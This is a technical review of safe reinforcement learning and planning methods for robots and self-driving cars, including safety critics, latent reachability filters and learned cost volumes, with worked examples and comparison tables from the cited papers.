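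In one simulated task, the agent had to get through a maze using only camera images. The physical test used a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cables make its movements imprecise. Using overhead images of 48 by 64 pixels, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. This test included only three runs per method and compared Recovery RL with only two others, the unconstrained agent and one with an adjustable penalty.

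Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation happened. The table gives the share of violations that happened while it was in control.

| Task | Recorded steps (violations) | In control: direct policy | In control: planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position readings | 10,000 (1,163) | 83% | 86% |
| Block extraction | 20,000 (363) | 95% | 98% |
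| Block extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 (896) | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, camera images | 20,000 (3,466) | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot, camera images | 6,000 (649) | 0% | not tested |

In ordinary block extraction, the critic raised an alarm before nearly every violation, but either the alarm came too late or the recovery policy failed. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control for any of the violations, so a better recovery policy could not have prevented them. These figures leave out the violations that the recovery policy prevented, so they are not miss rates, and the critic on the surgical robot may have caught many dangers and missed a few.

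In other tests on block extraction, performance fell sharply without the training on recorded violations, but much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning once the task began. A set of 1,000 recorded steps worked about as well as one of 20,000. The task policy rarely succeeded when it learned from executed actions instead of its own proposals. The planning version of the recovery policy did much better than the direct one, perhaps because planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

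An independent comparison by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, was less favourable to Recovery RL. On a simulated driving task with a speed limit, Recovery RL averaged a cost of 187 per episode, against 7 for a method with an adjustable penalty. On another, with dense traffic, it averaged 14 against 9, but reached the destination slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues think errors in the critic were probably the main cause of the higher costs.

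However, they trained every method without recorded violations, and Recovery RL's own tests suggest that it depends heavily on them. They also let episodes continue after a violation, because the cars learned poorly when episodes ended there, but kept the factor $(1-c)$ to stop the critic from overestimating. A car that speeds for one step can then get the same score as a car that speeds for 400, although the second car's total cost is much higher. The comparison is better evidence about Recovery RL without recorded violations than about the full method.

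### Rejecting actions without a recovery policy

SQRL uses the same kind of critic but has no second policy. The agent first trains on an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as walking slowly, and learns the critic there. It then learns a harder task with the critic fixed. At each step the algorithm samples several actions from the policy, discards those that score above the threshold, and chooses among the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. Training also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions, so fewer have to be discarded over time.

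Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated settings. In the first, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them, and it fell into the lava about 1 per cent of the time while learning. The threshold worked as intended, with the agent taking the longer route at 0.05 and the bridge at 0.2. In the second, a four-legged robot increased its walking speed from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second and fell about 5 per cent of the time, a third as often as an unconstrained agent. In the third, a robot hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but an unconstrained agent rotated it better.

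Bharadhwaj and colleagues start with no failure data and instead train their critic to overestimate risk. Their training objective adds a term to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Minimising this term lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises the scores of actions the current policy would take. These effects roughly cancel when the policy behaves as it did in the recordings, but scores rise for actions that the policy favours and the recordings lack. The scores are overestimates on average over the policy's actions, so a particular action can still score too low.

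The robot samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score, even if none passes the threshold. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the last round of training. It falls as the failure rate approaches $\chi$. Above $\chi$ it is negative, so no action with a score of 0 or more can pass.

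Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. One term in the bound grows with the size of the update and contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma=0.99$. The bound is therefore informative only if each update changes the policy very little. In five simulated tasks, their method cut failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Any method that has to learn what failure is from its own experience will have some failures. The robots failed quite often early in training, even with $\chi=0$, because the critic was still inaccurate.

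### Planning back to familiar states

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) deals with harm beyond the planning horizon by learning a safe set of states from which the robot has previously reached its goal. The method encodes each camera image as a latent state of 32 numbers and trains a classifier to recognise latent states that belong to this set. From these states, the robot can avoid violations by finishing the task as it did before.

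The planner searches over short action sequences in a learned dynamics model. It accepts a sequence only if a separate classifier predicts a low probability of violation at every step and the last state is likely to be in the safe set. The condition on the last state serves as a safety critic because it rules out plans that look harmless for a few steps but leave the robot in a state from which it has never recovered.

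Training on successful and failed runs alone would make the safe set too small, since a run can begin in a perfectly good state and fail because of a later mistake. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train the classifier $f$ towards

$$\max\big(\mathbb{1}[s_t\text{ led to success}],\;\gamma f(s_{t+1})\big).$$

If $\gamma=0.9$ and the next state scores 0.8, a state from a failed run gets a target of 0.72 instead of 0. The recursion resembles the safety critic's update, but it propagates evidence of success backwards rather than evidence of harm.

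In three simulated tasks and a physical cable-routing task, LS3 learned more efficiently than earlier algorithms while satisfying the constraints. It needs demonstrations of the task to start, whereas Recovery RL can start with only examples of constraint violations. LS3 suits robots that repeat one task from similar starting positions, because a robot that had to explore widely would find many harmless places outside its safe set.

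### A critic with a fixed horizon

Instead of the discounted score, Ju and colleagues predict whether the robot will stay up for the next $H$ steps, which is a simpler target. They label each recorded step by whether the episode ended in a failure within that window, and train a classifier on the labels. Unsafe labels count for less the further away the failure is, by a factor of 0.95 per step. The labels come from recorded outcomes, whereas Recovery RL's critic computes its targets partly from its own predictions for later steps. Errors can still spread between steps in Ju and colleagues' classifier, because a second loss term, with half the weight, links its outputs at neighbouring steps by penalising outputs that fall too fast when the robot is safe or rise too fast when it is not.

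The method keeps safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers and draws 80 per cent of each training batch from the unsafe one. This stops the critic from forgetting old failures once the robot rarely falls but, like reweighting, it inflates the predicted risk. If 5 per cent of real steps are unsafe, the sampling in effect weights unsafe steps about 76 times as heavily as safe ones. Without the discount on distant failures, a state with a true risk of 1 per cent would then get a predicted risk of about 43 per cent.

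To be more cautious, the method uses an ensemble of five critics and averages the most pessimistic 40 per cent of their outputs, which are the two lowest. If the critics put the chance of staying safe at 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, the combined score is 0.50, compared with a plain average of 0.75. When the score is too low, a safety filter shifts the proposed action in the direction that raises the score, and only as far as needed. The filter uses a single formula and needs no recovery policy. During training, the task policy also learns to propose actions close to the filtered ones.

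All the tests used a simulated four-legged robot. Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, on the last five steps of each episode, while random pushes disturbed the robot. (The paper uses "false positive" for an unsafe case that the critic calls safe, which is a miss in the terms used here.)

| Terrain and predictor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Average warning |
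|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Ju and colleagues | 8.0% | 7.4% | 30 steps |
| Flat, SafeFall | 16.8% | 1.6% | 12 steps |
| Uneven, Ju and colleagues | 17.6% | 6.1% | 25 steps |
| Uneven, SafeFall | 24.8% | 1.3% | 17 steps |

The new critic missed fewer falls and gave more warning, but it raised four to five times as many false alarms. At 50 steps per second, 30 steps is 0.6 seconds. These numbers may be unreliable, because the paper also reports accuracies of 55 to 62 per cent, but the error rates in the table imply at least 75 per cent. The window length is also unclear. The list of settings gives $H=5$, but when different windows were tested, 25 steps worked best, and 50 was worse because the critic became harder to train and too cautious.

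With the safety filter on, the robot completed more episodes than one with standard training or one with a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. The safety filter outperformed one built on SafeFall mainly when something pushed the robot. When the disturbance was noise in the robot's actions, the two filters did about equally well.

### One critic, one policy

A critic's score predicts what will happen under a particular policy. For example, two robots might be three steps from a hazard and moving towards it at the same speed, but only the first robot's policy will brake in time. With $\gamma=0.95$, the correct scores for coasting one more step are 0 and 0.86, respectively. Swapping the critics would produce a false alarm for the first robot and a miss for the second, even though each critic is accurate for the policy it was trained on.

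Srinivasan and colleagues faced this problem when choosing SQRL's training data. Early in training, the policy acts almost at random, so even a cautious action often comes just before a reckless one. A critic that learns from all this data will rate the cautious action as dangerous. They therefore train the critic on recent behaviour that the critic has already filtered. Ju and colleagues instead keep failures by old policies in their unsafe buffer, including some that the current policy would avoid. This protects against forgetting, but probably accounts for some of the false alarms.

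Recovery RL's critic would underestimate risk if an engineer removed the recovery policy and kept using the critic to warn of danger. The critic learns from the task policy and recovery policy acting together, so a low score may mean only that the recovery policy usually prevents a violation. Small policy changes can still be harmless, as when SQRL's walking robot sped up while its critic stayed fixed.

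The critic also scores actions that never appeared in the data, and a robot that searches for the lowest score will tend to pick actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose 100 candidate actions all have a true risk of 0.30, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the 100 scores will then be about 0.05 on average, and the robot will pick that action even though its true risk is still 0.30.

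Using the higher of two critics' estimates, raising the scores of unfamiliar actions, and averaging the estimates of an ensemble's pessimistic members all reduce this error but don't remove it. SQRL's safety proof assumes an exact critic and training data that cover every state and action the robot will meet later. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues started their recordings equally often from the left and right sides of the workspace to limit such errors. The recovery policy was still inactive each time the robot violated a constraint, though gaps in the data may not have been the reason.

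## Failure classifiers and the worst-case safety value

The safety value is calculated as if the robot will act as safely as it can from now on, so it depends on the robot's situation, its physical abilities and the definition of failure. Unlike a safety critic's score, it does not depend on the policy that performs the task.

The calculation starts from a failure classifier $\ell$. From here on, $z$ stands for the whole latent state and $z'$ for the next one. Since negative outputs mark violations, high numbers are good here, whereas a high output from a cost head or safety critic means danger. The safety value is

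$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}V(z')\Big\}.$$

The maximum selects the best available action, and the minimum keeps the lowest safety value along the trajectory that follows. Control engineers call this method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s. It cannot steer, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². Let $\ell$ be the distance to the wall, negative beyond it. The classifier outputs +10, which is positive because the car has not hit the wall. But the car needs $10^2/(2\times 4)=12.5$ m to stop. Even with full braking, it would stop 2.5 m beyond the wall, so the safety value is −2.5. At 8 m/s, it would need only 8 m, and the value would be +2.

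An expected-cost budget, by contrast, allows some crashes. If each crash has a cost of 1, a policy that crashes once in 100 episodes has an expected cost of 0.01 per episode, which is within a budget of 0.02. Over 10,000 episodes, that budget would permit 200 crashes on average, including ones that the car could easily have avoided. The worst-case criterion rules out avoidable crashes, however much reward the policy earns.

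### The discounted version

The equation above has more than one solution. If $\ell$ never falls below −100, for example, a value of −100 in every state also satisfies it, although it would mean that every state is hopeless. Training therefore uses a discounted version:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, the solution is unique and repeated updates converge to it, but the warning comes later, as with a safety critic. Suppose $\ell$ is +1 until an unavoidable failure $k$ steps ahead and −1 from then on. The discounted value is then $1-2\gamma^k$, which is negative only if the failure is at most 13 steps away with $\gamma=0.95$, or at most 6,931 steps away with $\gamma=0.9999$.

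The safety value uses an expectation over next states because many world models are stochastic. "Worst case" therefore refers to the worst moment in time, not the worst random outcome. If an action leads to a state with value +1 nine times out of ten and to a state with value −1 otherwise, the average is +0.8 and the action looks safe. A more cautious designer could replace the average with the lowest value among several sampled next states.

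### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applied this calculation to the latent states of a world model. In the main experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. That constraint would be very hard to write as a formula, but a spill is easy to see in a camera image.

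They first recorded 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were clean pick-ups and 150 were spills. In each run with a spill, they marked the frame where it began and counted every later frame as a failure, which took one person about two and a half hours. They trained a world model on the recordings, then trained the classifier on the labelled latent states with the loss

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max\big(0,\,\delta-\ell(z)\big)+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}}\max\big(0,\,\delta+\ell(z)\big).$$

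The loss is zero when every safe state scores at least $\delta$ and every failed state scores at most $-\delta$. Without the margin $\delta$, a classifier that always output 0 would also have zero loss. Because the loss averages over safe and failed states separately, the two classes have equal total weight even when failures are rare.

The safety value is then learned by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts, with $\gamma = 0.9999$. The rollouts start from recorded observations, so the real robot does not have to spill anything more. The same training produces a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest safety value, so nobody has to demonstrate how to recover.

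When the robot operates, the world model predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. The action can come from any source, including a person with a remote control. If the predicted state's safety value is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over for that step. In theory $\varepsilon$ can be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors.

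### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The most precise test used a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, because the exact safety value could be computed. The filter that used camera images and the car's heading missed about 1.4 per cent of unsafe states and raised false alarms in 2.7 per cent of safe ones. A filter given the car's exact position missed 5 per cent and raised false alarms in 1 per cent. The paper's F1 score of 0.984 for the image-based filter treats safe states as the positive class, and the same counts give about 0.95 for unsafe states. The fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where it could be avoided.

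The result depends on what the world model has learned about the robot's abilities. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have prevented failure.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch or tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier's output didn't turn negative until step 28, when they had fallen. Nakamura and colleagues also built a filter with SQRL's discounted risk critic, using the same world model and classifier, and ran each method 50 times.

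| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Safety value | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The safety value prevented only one more failure than the stricter SQRL filter, but it let the arm complete its task far more often. The comparison covers only two SQRL thresholds, and one between them might have done better than either.

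The Skittles test used a task policy deliberately trained to be bad, on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag and without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost a single Skittle. A good task policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter.

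The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model had not learned how they move.

### Why a classifier is a poor measure of distance

In the car example, $\ell$ was a distance in metres. A learned classifier has no such scale, because its loss is zero once every safe state scores above $\delta$. It can output almost the same number at 100 m from a wall as at 1 m. The safety value then stays near its maximum until the last point where braking still works, and drops abruptly after that.

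A filter that only switches between two policies can cope with this, since it needs to know only which side of the threshold the value is on. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted a gentler filter that picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Their rule comes from control barrier functions, a standard tool for keeping a system inside a safe region. An action $a$ passes if

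$$Q(z,a)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\alpha\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}})-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the safety value after taking $a$, and $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback policy's action. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0$, an action can use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. A car with 10 m to spare could give up 1 m in the next step, then 0.9 m, so it would slow down gradually. If the value is instead flat until it drops, every action passes until the last moment.

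One method makes the classifier smoother by taking points on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one, and penalising the classifier when its slope there differs from a chosen number. The classifier's output then falls gradually from safe to failed, and training still needs only the original yes-or-no labels. However, the slope is measured in latent space, where equal distances need not mean equal changes in danger.

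The paper proves that the steepness of the safety value is at most proportional to that of the classifier, provided that nearby states do not drift apart too quickly. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the gap between two states could grow by no more than about 0.01 per cent per step. Under this condition, a smooth classifier guarantees a smooth value. The bound does not show that a steep classifier always gives a steep value, and the evidence for that comes from the paper's experiments.

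The second problem is a version of the mismatch between critics and policies. The value network learns mostly from the fallback policy's actions, but the gentler filter uses it to compare actions close to the task policy's. Half of the training rollouts therefore come from the task policy and half from the fallback policy.

In a simulated driving task, the slope penalty cut the classifier's largest one-step change by 86 per cent. With the penalty, the gentler filter changed the steering by 45 per cent less than a switching filter did, compared with 13 per cent less without it. Most of that difference arose because the switching filter made larger corrections with the smoother classifier. The penalty reduced the gentler filter's average correction from 1.3 to 1.1.

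The results on the Skittles task are much stronger. Nakamura and colleagues ran 60 trials per method, divided equally among three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gentler, without slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gentler, with slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but did not help the robot complete any more lifts. From the starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled, the gentler filter guided the arm to a safe grasp and succeeded every time. Its remaining failures to lift came from a position where the task policy's behaviour varied and the filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations the policy had not learned to handle. In a separate test with a scripted unsafe lift, the robot moved erratically and spilled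 in 20 per cent of trials when the training rollouts came only from the fallback policy.

### Choosing the constraint at run time

A failure classifier fixes the meaning of failure during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change it later by supplying an image of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets lying in a particular part of a table. The world model encodes the image as a latent state $z_c$, and a small network called a projector maps both $z$ and $z_c$ to vectors that keep only the features relevant to failure. The margin is the negative of the similarity between these vectors:

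$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\,\text{sim}(z,z_c).$$

Failure now means a margin below a threshold that the designer calibrates on labelled pairs of images, instead of a margin below 0. The value network takes $z_c$ as an extra input. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden outcome, so one network learns to handle many constraints.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with 50 different constraint images. The filter missed 8.2 per cent of unsafe states, compared with 4.1 per cent for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. False alarm rates were similar, at 3.4 and 2.9 per cent. Without the projector, the first filter missed 48 per cent of unsafe states, because the raw latent states of two images can be similar for reasons unrelated to the constraint.

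On a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table, AnySafe kept the objects away from the forbidden region more reliably than three separate filters, each trained for one region. When the user supplied an image of a spot between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. This flexibility requires more detailed labels, because the projector was trained on the objects' positions in 300 recorded runs. AnySafe also works only for images like those in the world model's training data.

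It would be more convenient to specify what to avoid in words than in images. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box" in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the camera-based version cut collisions from 76 to 46 per cent of episodes, but successful placements fell from 100 to 40 per cent. The filter responded to the instruction. When the controller steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched it in 26 per cent of runs if the instruction named it and in 74 per cent if it did not.

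Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter on exact distances from the simulator because vision-language models were too unreliable to label failures. The best of the eleven models they tested, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, missed 44 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 5 per cent of safe images.

### Reachability in FOSP

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) uses reachability to train the task policy itself. The method builds on SafeDreamer and estimates $u$, the probability that the current policy will never violate the constraint from a given state. In simplified form, training then favours actions with a high

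$$u\,A_r-(1-u)\,A_c,$$

where $A_r$ is the extra reward an action brings compared with the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and $A_c$ is the extra cost. When $u$ is 0.95, the policy mostly pursues reward, and when $u$ is 0.1, it mostly tries to reduce harm. Because $u$ describes the current policy and involves no maximum over actions, it is closer to an undiscounted safety critic than to the safety value.

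The agent first learns offline from 600 recorded episodes per task, collected in equal numbers by a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. It then continues learning online with a new policy while the offline policy stays fixed. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the agent picks one at random, giving a higher probability to the action with the better balance of predicted reward and cost.

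On five camera-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, FOSP ended with an average cost of 0.54 and a reward of 16.6, compared with 1.01 and 12.5 for SafeDreamer after the same two stages. The difference in cost comes entirely from PointButton1, and SafeDreamer's average cost on the other four tasks was slightly lower.

Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a real arm with obstacles that were absent from the recordings. The arm hit something in 50 to 60 per cent of runs before online learning, 40 to 45 per cent during it, and 20 to 30 per cent afterwards.

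### When a worst-case criterion is worth its caution

The main argument for caution, made by Cao and Bansal (2026) in *When World Models Lie*, is that a safety failure is irreversible, whereas a robot that doesn't finish its task can try again. This is convincing for a robot arm that can hold still, but weaker where stopping is dangerous, as on a motorway, unless the failure classifier also counts being hit from behind as a failure.

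An expected-cost budget is a better fit for small harms that add up, such as wear on a machine or brief contact with a hazard zone. Forbidding these completely could make a task impossible. A criterion that ruled out every chance of failure could also make a task impossible, because in a random environment almost every action has some chance of ending in failure.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how often a safety filter rejects safe actions in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The filter predicts whether the ball would touch a wall or block during the proposed push or while braking afterwards. It assumes braking as the fallback instead of searching for the best fallback action. With a separate image encoder trained on safety labels, a filter set to miss 20 per cent of hazardous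 actions rejected 4 per cent of safe ones. It rejected 16 per cent at a miss rate of 2 per cent, and 28 per cent at a miss rate of 0.2 per cent.

The planner could still reach the goal when a filter refused some safe actions. Without a filter, it reached the goal in 72 per cent of the episodes where the goal was reachable, and 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. With this filter, set to miss 2 per cent of hazardous actions, it reached the goal just as often and collisions fell to 7 per cent. A filter that used the planner's own latent state cut collisions to 4 per cent, but the planner reached the goal only 39 per cent of the time. Mootz and colleagues attribute the difference to that latent state lacking information about the block. Much of the lost performance therefore came from poor information, which a less strict safety criterion would not have fixed.

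The safety value can also be too optimistic, because it covers only futures the world model can predict. Cao and Bansal trained a filter for a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The filter intervened too late and the car hit an obstacle, because the safety value was still based on the normal speed.

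## Cost volumes and collision scores in driving planners

A safety filter checks one proposed action at a time, while planners for self-driving cars more often compare many complete trajectories, each a few seconds long, and use learned costs to choose among them. These costs can come from a cost volume, a grid of predicted costs around the car with a separate slice for each future time.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, and in three seconds a pedestrian will be crossing its lane 30 m ahead. The cost volume has three time slices, and the planner considers three trajectories.

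| Trajectory | Cost at 1 s | Cost at 2 s | Cost at 3 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 1 (10 m ahead) | 2 (20 m ahead) | 60 (30 m ahead) | 63 |
| Move to the left lane | 1 (10 m ahead) | 15 (20 m, left lane) | 12 (30 m, left lane) | 28 |
| Brake to a stop | 3 (7.5 m ahead) | 3 (10 m ahead) | 4 (10 m ahead) | 10 |

The cell 30 m ahead might have a cost of only 2 in the one-second slice, when the pedestrian is still on the pavement. The planner adds up the costs in each row and brakes, because braking has the lowest total.

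### The Neural Motion Planner

The Neural Motion Planner, which a team from Uber and the University of Toronto first published in 2019, learns a cost volume from recorded human driving. In *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021), the network takes in the last second of LiDAR scans and a detailed map of lanes and traffic lights. It detects other vehicles, forecasts their positions, and outputs a cost volume that has cells 20 cm wide and covers the next three seconds.

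A separate procedure with no learned parts samples trajectories that the car could physically drive. Half are straight lines and the rest are circles or spirals, each with a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s². The planner adds up the costs of the cells that each trajectory passes through and picks the trajectory with the lowest total.

Nobody can say what the correct cost of a cell is, so the training data contain no labels for it. They contain only the trajectory that the human driver took. Training therefore compares that trajectory with sampled alternatives, using a max-margin loss:

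$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}=\max_i\sum_t\big[\hat c^{\,t}-c_i^{\,t}+d_i^{\,t}+\rho_i^{\,t}\big]_+$$

Here $\hat c^{\,t}$ is the cost of the human driver's cell at time $t$, $c_i^{\,t}$ is the cost of alternative $i$'s cell, and $d_i^{\,t}$ is the distance between the two cells. The penalty $\rho_i^{\,t}$ is a fixed number if the alternative hits something or breaks a traffic rule at that time, and 0 otherwise. The operator $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with 0.

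Suppose the human's cell has a cost of 5, and an alternative's cell 2 m away has a cost of 8. The gap of 3 is larger than the required 2, so the loss is 0. If the alternative hits another car and the penalty is 10, the required gap rises to 12 and the loss is 9. Because the loss takes the maximum over $i$, each training step corrects only the alternative with the largest loss.

Zeng and colleagues tested the planner on 1,000 recorded scenarios from North American cities. They counted a collision if the plan overlapped another vehicle's recorded position within three seconds.

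| Planner | Collisions | Touched a solid yellow line | Distance from human driver at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost volume | 0.78% | 2.99% | 2.35 m |
| Hand-designed cost | 2.21% | 5.02% | 2.99 m |
| Direct imitation | 1.72% | 5.38% | 1.92 m |
| Following the car ahead | 2.39% | 0.64% | 2.80 m |

The planner with the hand-designed cost sampled trajectories in the same way. Its cost was 0 on the roads the car could take, 255 inside the box around a detected object and 100 everywhere else. This rule is crude and lacks even a safety margin around other vehicles, so the comparison does not show that learned costs beat a carefully engineered one. When Zeng and colleagues removed the penalty $\rho$ from training, the learned planner's collisions rose to 1.40 per cent. Over 40 per cent of its advantage therefore came from explicitly penalising dangerous or illegal alternatives during training.

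### What the cost means

Training determines only the differences between costs, so the total of 63 in the first example does not mean a 63 per cent chance of a collision. If the cost of every cell in one time slice rose by 100, every trajectory's total would rise by 100, and neither the planner's choice nor the training loss would change. Zeng and colleagues clip costs to between −1,000 and 1,000 to stop them from drifting.

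Those differences also reflect both danger and deviation from the human driver's behavior. The cost of an empty lane 4 m to the left has to be at least 4 higher than that of the human's position, even if the lane is just as safe. One trajectory always has the lowest cost, even when all of them end in a crash. To use the cost as an alarm, an engineer would first have to check it against recorded collisions.

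*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) describes a camera-only planner that turns similar costs into a probability distribution over 1,000 template trajectories. The probabilities estimate which template the human driver would follow. Because they add up to 1, two equally good templates might each get 0.5 even if neither is dangerous.

### Occupancy in MP3, and ST-P3

*MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) predicts the probability that a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist will occupy each grid cell, which has a clearer meaning than a learned cost. The network estimates which cells are occupied now and how fast their contents are moving, then carries the occupancy forward in half-second steps for five seconds. If the probability of something moving into a cell is 0.3 from one neighbour and 0.2 from another, the cell's next occupancy probability is $1-0.7\times0.8=0.44$.

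The collision cost at each moment is the highest occupancy probability among the cells under the car. A barely visible cyclist therefore still adds some cost. An object detector with a confidence threshold might discard the cyclist, and the planner would have no way to account for them.

Even with perfect occupancy predictions, this cost can be lower than the true collision probability. If a pedestrian has a 0.3 probability of being in each of two cells under the car, and can't be in both, the cost is 0.3 but the chance of hitting the pedestrian is 0.6. The planner also adds costs for the route, lane position, following distance and comfort, with weights learned through a max-margin loss. The total is again only useful for ranking trajectories, although an engineer can still read the collision part separately.

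Casas and colleagues tested MP3 in 164 difficult simulated scenarios, where recorded traffic begins to react once the car departs from the recording. MP3 completed 74 per cent of them without a collision or other failure, compared with 23 per cent for the Neural Motion Planner. Much of that gap comes from route-following rather than collisions, because the Neural Motion Planner received no route commands and left the route in 64 per cent of scenarios. Distance driven per collision is a better comparison, at 1,037 m for MP3 and 332 m for the Neural Motion Planner. A version of the Neural Motion Planner with route commands drove 159 m per collision.

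*ST-P3* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) returned to a learned cost volume but replaced LiDAR with cameras. Its network takes the last three frames from each of six cameras. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, and lists a collision rate at three seconds of 1.27 per cent for ST-P3 and 1.92 per cent for the Neural Motion Planner.

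### Scoring a fixed set of trajectories

A planner can also score whole trajectories without a grid. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) grouped 700,000 recorded trajectories into up to 8,192 typical ones, each four seconds long. A simulator used the exact positions of other road users to score each typical trajectory in every training scene for collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. The network then learned to predict these scores from camera images and LiDAR, with a separate head for each score and a cross-entropy loss.

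A collision score of 0.9 therefore has a definite meaning. The head estimates a 90 per cent chance that the simulator would record no collision for which the car was at fault. To choose a trajectory, the planner maximises

$$w_1\ln S_{\text{im}}+w_2\ln S_{\text{NC}}+w_3\ln S_{\text{DAC}}+w_4\ln\big(5S_{\text{TTC}}+2S_{\text{C}}+5S_{\text{EP}}\big),$$

where $S_{\text{im}}$ measures similarity to human driving, and the other scores stand for no at-fault collision (NC), drivable-area compliance (DAC), time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP).

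Li and colleagues searched for the best-performing weights, which were typically between 0.1 and 1 for $w_2$ and between 1 and 10 for $w_4$. At $w_2=0.1$, a fall in the collision score from 0.99 to 0.01 lowers a trajectory's overall score by only 0.46. At $w_4=10$, a 5 per cent rise in the last bracket raises it by 0.49. A trajectory about to crash would usually lose time-to-collision points as well, but the weights clearly do not reflect how much a collision matters.

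The benchmark in these experiments, NAVSIM, combines the same components into a score for each scene:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

A trajectory that scores 0.8 on progress and full marks on everything else gets 0.92, and one that causes a crash gets 0. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports that the standard test has 12,146 scenes and notes that multiplying the components' averages does not give the average score. A second version of the benchmark uses a score called EPDMS, which also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

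Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SparseDriveV2* that Hydra-MDP kept improving with more trajectories, its EPDMS rising from 85.0 with 1,024 to 87.4 with 16,384, but 32,768 did not fit in a 48 GB processor's memory. SparseDriveV2 therefore stores paths and speeds separately. Its 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles combine into 262,144 trajectories, 32 times as many as the usual 8,192.

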